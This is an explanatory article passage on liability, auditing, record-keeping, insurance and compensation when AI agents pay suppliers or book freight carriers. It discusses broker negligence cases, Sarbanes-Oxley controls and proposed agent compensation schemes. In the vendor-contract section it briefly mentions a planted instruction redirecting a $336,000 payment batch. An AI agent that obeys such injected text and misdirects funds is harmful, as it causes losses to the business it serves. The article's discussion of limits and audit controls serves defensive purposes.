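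The two sides also dispute the facts. The victims' side presented evidence that the driver had told the broker, C.H. Robinson, that he was too sick to continue. C.H. Robinson denies any contact with him and says it rescheduled the load after the carrier reported that he had stopped. The carrier, Lupus Superior, had completed nearly 270 loads for C.H. Robinson's customers. It held a "satisfactory" federal rating, the highest available, both before and after the crash.

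### Reasonable checks when software chooses the carrier

The two cases create opposing risks for a broker, which may be liable for careless selection if it checks too little, or as the driver's employer if it supervises too closely. Brandon Wiseman, a trucking safety consultant quoted by Fusable, says the practices that suggest control include monitoring drivers' hours, reading their electronic logs and phoning them directly.

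Agents make this worse because they make it easy for a broker to supervise drivers closely, for example by phoning every driver twice a day, which ten dispatchers couldn't do. It is safer to focus on checks before the booking and have the agent send questions about a moving truck to the carrier's dispatcher. The driver and truck still need to be verified at pickup to prevent theft, but a single identity check looks much less like control than daily instructions do.

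No government standard defines a safe carrier. Fewer than 5% of about 700,000 US carriers have a federal rating, according to Fusable, so an agent that books only carriers with a satisfactory rating would exclude nearly all of them. Many brokers use the share of a carrier's inspections in which officers took a truck off the road. That rate is unreliable when a carrier has had few inspections. If the average is 20%, a typical carrier with two inspections has a 36% chance of at least one failure, which gives it a rate of 50% or more. An agent that rejects every carrier above the average would therefore reject more than a third of these typical carriers by chance.

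A defensible policy might reject carriers with conditional ratings outright, ignore inspection rates based on fewer than, say, 20 inspections, and refer unrated carriers with little history to a person for review. Someone with authority should approve that policy in writing. Software can then apply it to every load, though one bad rule would affect thousands of bookings.

Montgomery's claim depends on what the broker "knew (or should have known)", so what the agent has read also matters. If an agent retrieves a warning about a carrier's brakes and books the carrier anyway, the log will be strong evidence against the broker. Deleting the log wouldn't help, since the broker should have known about a public warning regardless. Not checking wouldn't protect the broker either, although a bank can keep its protection under Article 4A by not comparing names with numbers.

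Brokers are already becoming more selective. The broker Landstar cut its approved carriers from more than 100,000 to about 64,000. Fusable presents this as an effect of *Montgomery*, but the count starts in mid-2022, so much of the cut may have come before the ruling. The brokers' trade association has asked the FMCSA for a single standard, which would also give software a clearer rule to apply.

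Shippers face less legal risk as long as they let others choose the carrier. Texas courts have twice this year refused to hold a shipper liable for a crash involving its freight. In the more recent case, FreightWaves reports, the judges found no evidence that the manufacturer Atlas Aerospace had controlled which carrier, truck or driver moved its goods. The jam maker is in much the same position if it hires a broker, but if it uses its own agent to choose carriers, it is making that choice itself and may take on a broker's risk without a broker's insurance.

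### What public companies must show

A payment to the right account can still cause legal trouble if a company can't show that its books are under control. US securities law requires public companies to keep accurate books and to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". Because authorization can be general, a company doesn't need a signature on each payment an agent makes if management has approved the kind of payment, the limits and the process.

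Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must report each year on whether its internal control over financial reporting works. At larger companies, the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. Management can't call the controls effective if they have a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant misstatement going unnoticed.

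That test covers errors that could happen as well as those that have. One wrong payment of $8,400 won't materially affect the accounts of a company that earns $50 million. But if an agent can post any entry to any account and nobody checks its work, the company may have a material weakness even if the agent has never made an error.

When no person approved an entry, an auditor needs other evidence that a control worked. This evidence is fairly easy to get for ordinary software, because an automated rule such as a three-way match with a zero quantity tolerance treats the same documents the same way every time. Under the US auditing standard for internal control, an auditor who has tested such a rule can rely on the result in later years if the program hasn't changed and the company controls who can change it.

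An agent may not handle the same case the same way every time, and its vendor may replace the model mid-year. Sampling only partly solves this problem. Auditors often test about 25 cases of a control that operates many times a day, and by the rule used earlier for parallel runs, 25 correct cases support only the conclusion that the error rate is below 12%.

A more practical approach is to treat the agent like a clerk and test the fixed rules around it. The auditor can try to release a $10,001 payment against a $10,000 limit, check who can edit the limit, and confirm that the agent's login can't approve what it has prepared, since separation of duties applies to agents as well. The auditor can then review what the company's staff found in their random samples and what they did about it. Fixed rules can't determine whether account codes and estimates are right, so this human sampling has to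 be the main check on them.

### The record of one payment

A good record lets someone who wasn't involved reconstruct why the agent made a payment. In the replacement parts example, the supplier delivered 96 of 100 parts but billed $5,200 for the full order. Suppose a recount confirmed the shortage, and the agent then paid $4,992 for the 96 parts without review, under a limit the treasurer had raised to $10,000.

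| Record | What the jam maker keeps |
|---|---|
| Authority given | The treasurer's dated approval for the agent to pay for goods received from existing suppliers, up to $10,000 |
| Inputs read | Copies of the order, the invoice, the receipt for 96 parts, the recount and the supplier's bank details as they stood that day |
| Rule applied | The 5% price tolerance, the zero quantity tolerance and the rule to pay only for what arrived, with their version numbers |
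| Model version | The exact model, its instructions and the tools it could use |
| Action | Every tool call, the payment of $4,992, the account number, the time and the login |
| Outcome | The bank's confirmation, and the supplier's later credit note for $208 |

Copies are necessary because the original records can change. If a clerk later corrects the receipt to 100, a link to the current receipt would make a correct payment look wrong. A broker also needs a copy of the carrier's safety data from the time of booking.

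Recording the model version helps the company find other payments with the same fault, but it doesn't let anyone replay the decision exactly, because a model can produce different output from the same inputs and the vendor may have withdrawn that version. The company should therefore save the agent's inputs and output, including its explanation.

If the payment crosses company boundaries, the signed proof of authority should go into the same file. Luitel notes that Google's payment protocol doesn't specify how long each company must keep its evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. More than five years passed between the *Lipe* crash and the verdict, so keeping logs for only a year would be far too short. Seven years, the period for which US auditors must keep their papers, is a sensible minimum.

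Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's and the payment service's files.

### Vendor contracts, insurance and compensation

The jam maker's contract with the agent's vendor determines whether the vendor repays some of a loss, but doesn't change what the jam maker owes its bank or suppliers. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If the jam maker pays $26,000 a year and a planted instruction redirects the $336,000 batch in the earlier example, the vendor would repay less than 8% of the loss under such a cap.

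A vendor will rarely agree to cover losses from every decision its agent makes, which is somewhat reasonable because the customer supplies the data and sets the limits. The vendor has a weaker case for refusing to pay when its software allows a payment that exceeds a hard limit. The customer should ask for a higher liability cap for that kind of failure, advance notice of any model change, and access to the logs even after the contract ends.

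Insurance may not cover losses that an agent causes. Crime policies often cover money that a fraudster tricks a company into sending, but with a low limit and sometimes only if someone called to verify the request. A policy that covers an "employee" who relied on a false instruction may not cover an agent that did the same. Crime policies generally don't cover accidental duplicate payments, because no crime took place. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had the option of adding standard wording to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. A company should get its insurer's answers on these points in writing before it drops human sign-off.

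In freight, liability claims can exceed the limits of any ordinary insurance policy. Federal law requires many carriers to have only $750,000 of insurance, which is one reason injured people also sue the broker. C.H. Robinson, a large broker, is insured until the end of 2026 and has begun talks with insurers about higher premiums, according to FreightCaviar.

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies, Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs, proposed a compensation scheme designed for agents in April 2026. The article claims that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses money. Many vendors have no such obligation, but the law does assign the loss, usually to the user.

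The original proposal, *Quantifying Trust* (2026), sets out the Agentic Risk Standard, which covers how payments, collateral, claims and reimbursement work over the course of a job. For a task such as writing a report, a third party holds the user's fee in escrow until someone verifies the work. When an agent handles the user's money, its provider also posts collateral, and an underwriter can promise to reimburse the user in exchange for a premium. A job can end with the fee released, the payment refunded, the collateral forfeited or a claim paid. *RAILS* (2026), a later proposal, describes a clearing system whose instructions would trigger each of these outcomes.

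*Quantifying Trust* deliberately leaves the hard part, pricing the risk, to others. A premium has to cover the average loss per payment, plus the underwriter's costs and profit. If the average payment is $8,400 and half of it can be recovered after an error, the average loss is 42 cents per payment at one error in 10,000 payments and $4.20 at one in 1,000. The higher figure is about the whole labour saving per payment at Coupa's customer. An underwriter couldn't rule out much of that range even after 3,000 payments without an error, so it would have to charge for its uncertainty or ask for a longer record.

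The scheme also needs someone to decide whether the agent failed. That is easy if the agent pays an invoice twice, but if it pays a consultant for advice that nobody can confirm, the user and the provider may disagree about whether it made an error. Because the scheme reimburses only users, a motorist injured by a badly chosen carrier would still have to sue.
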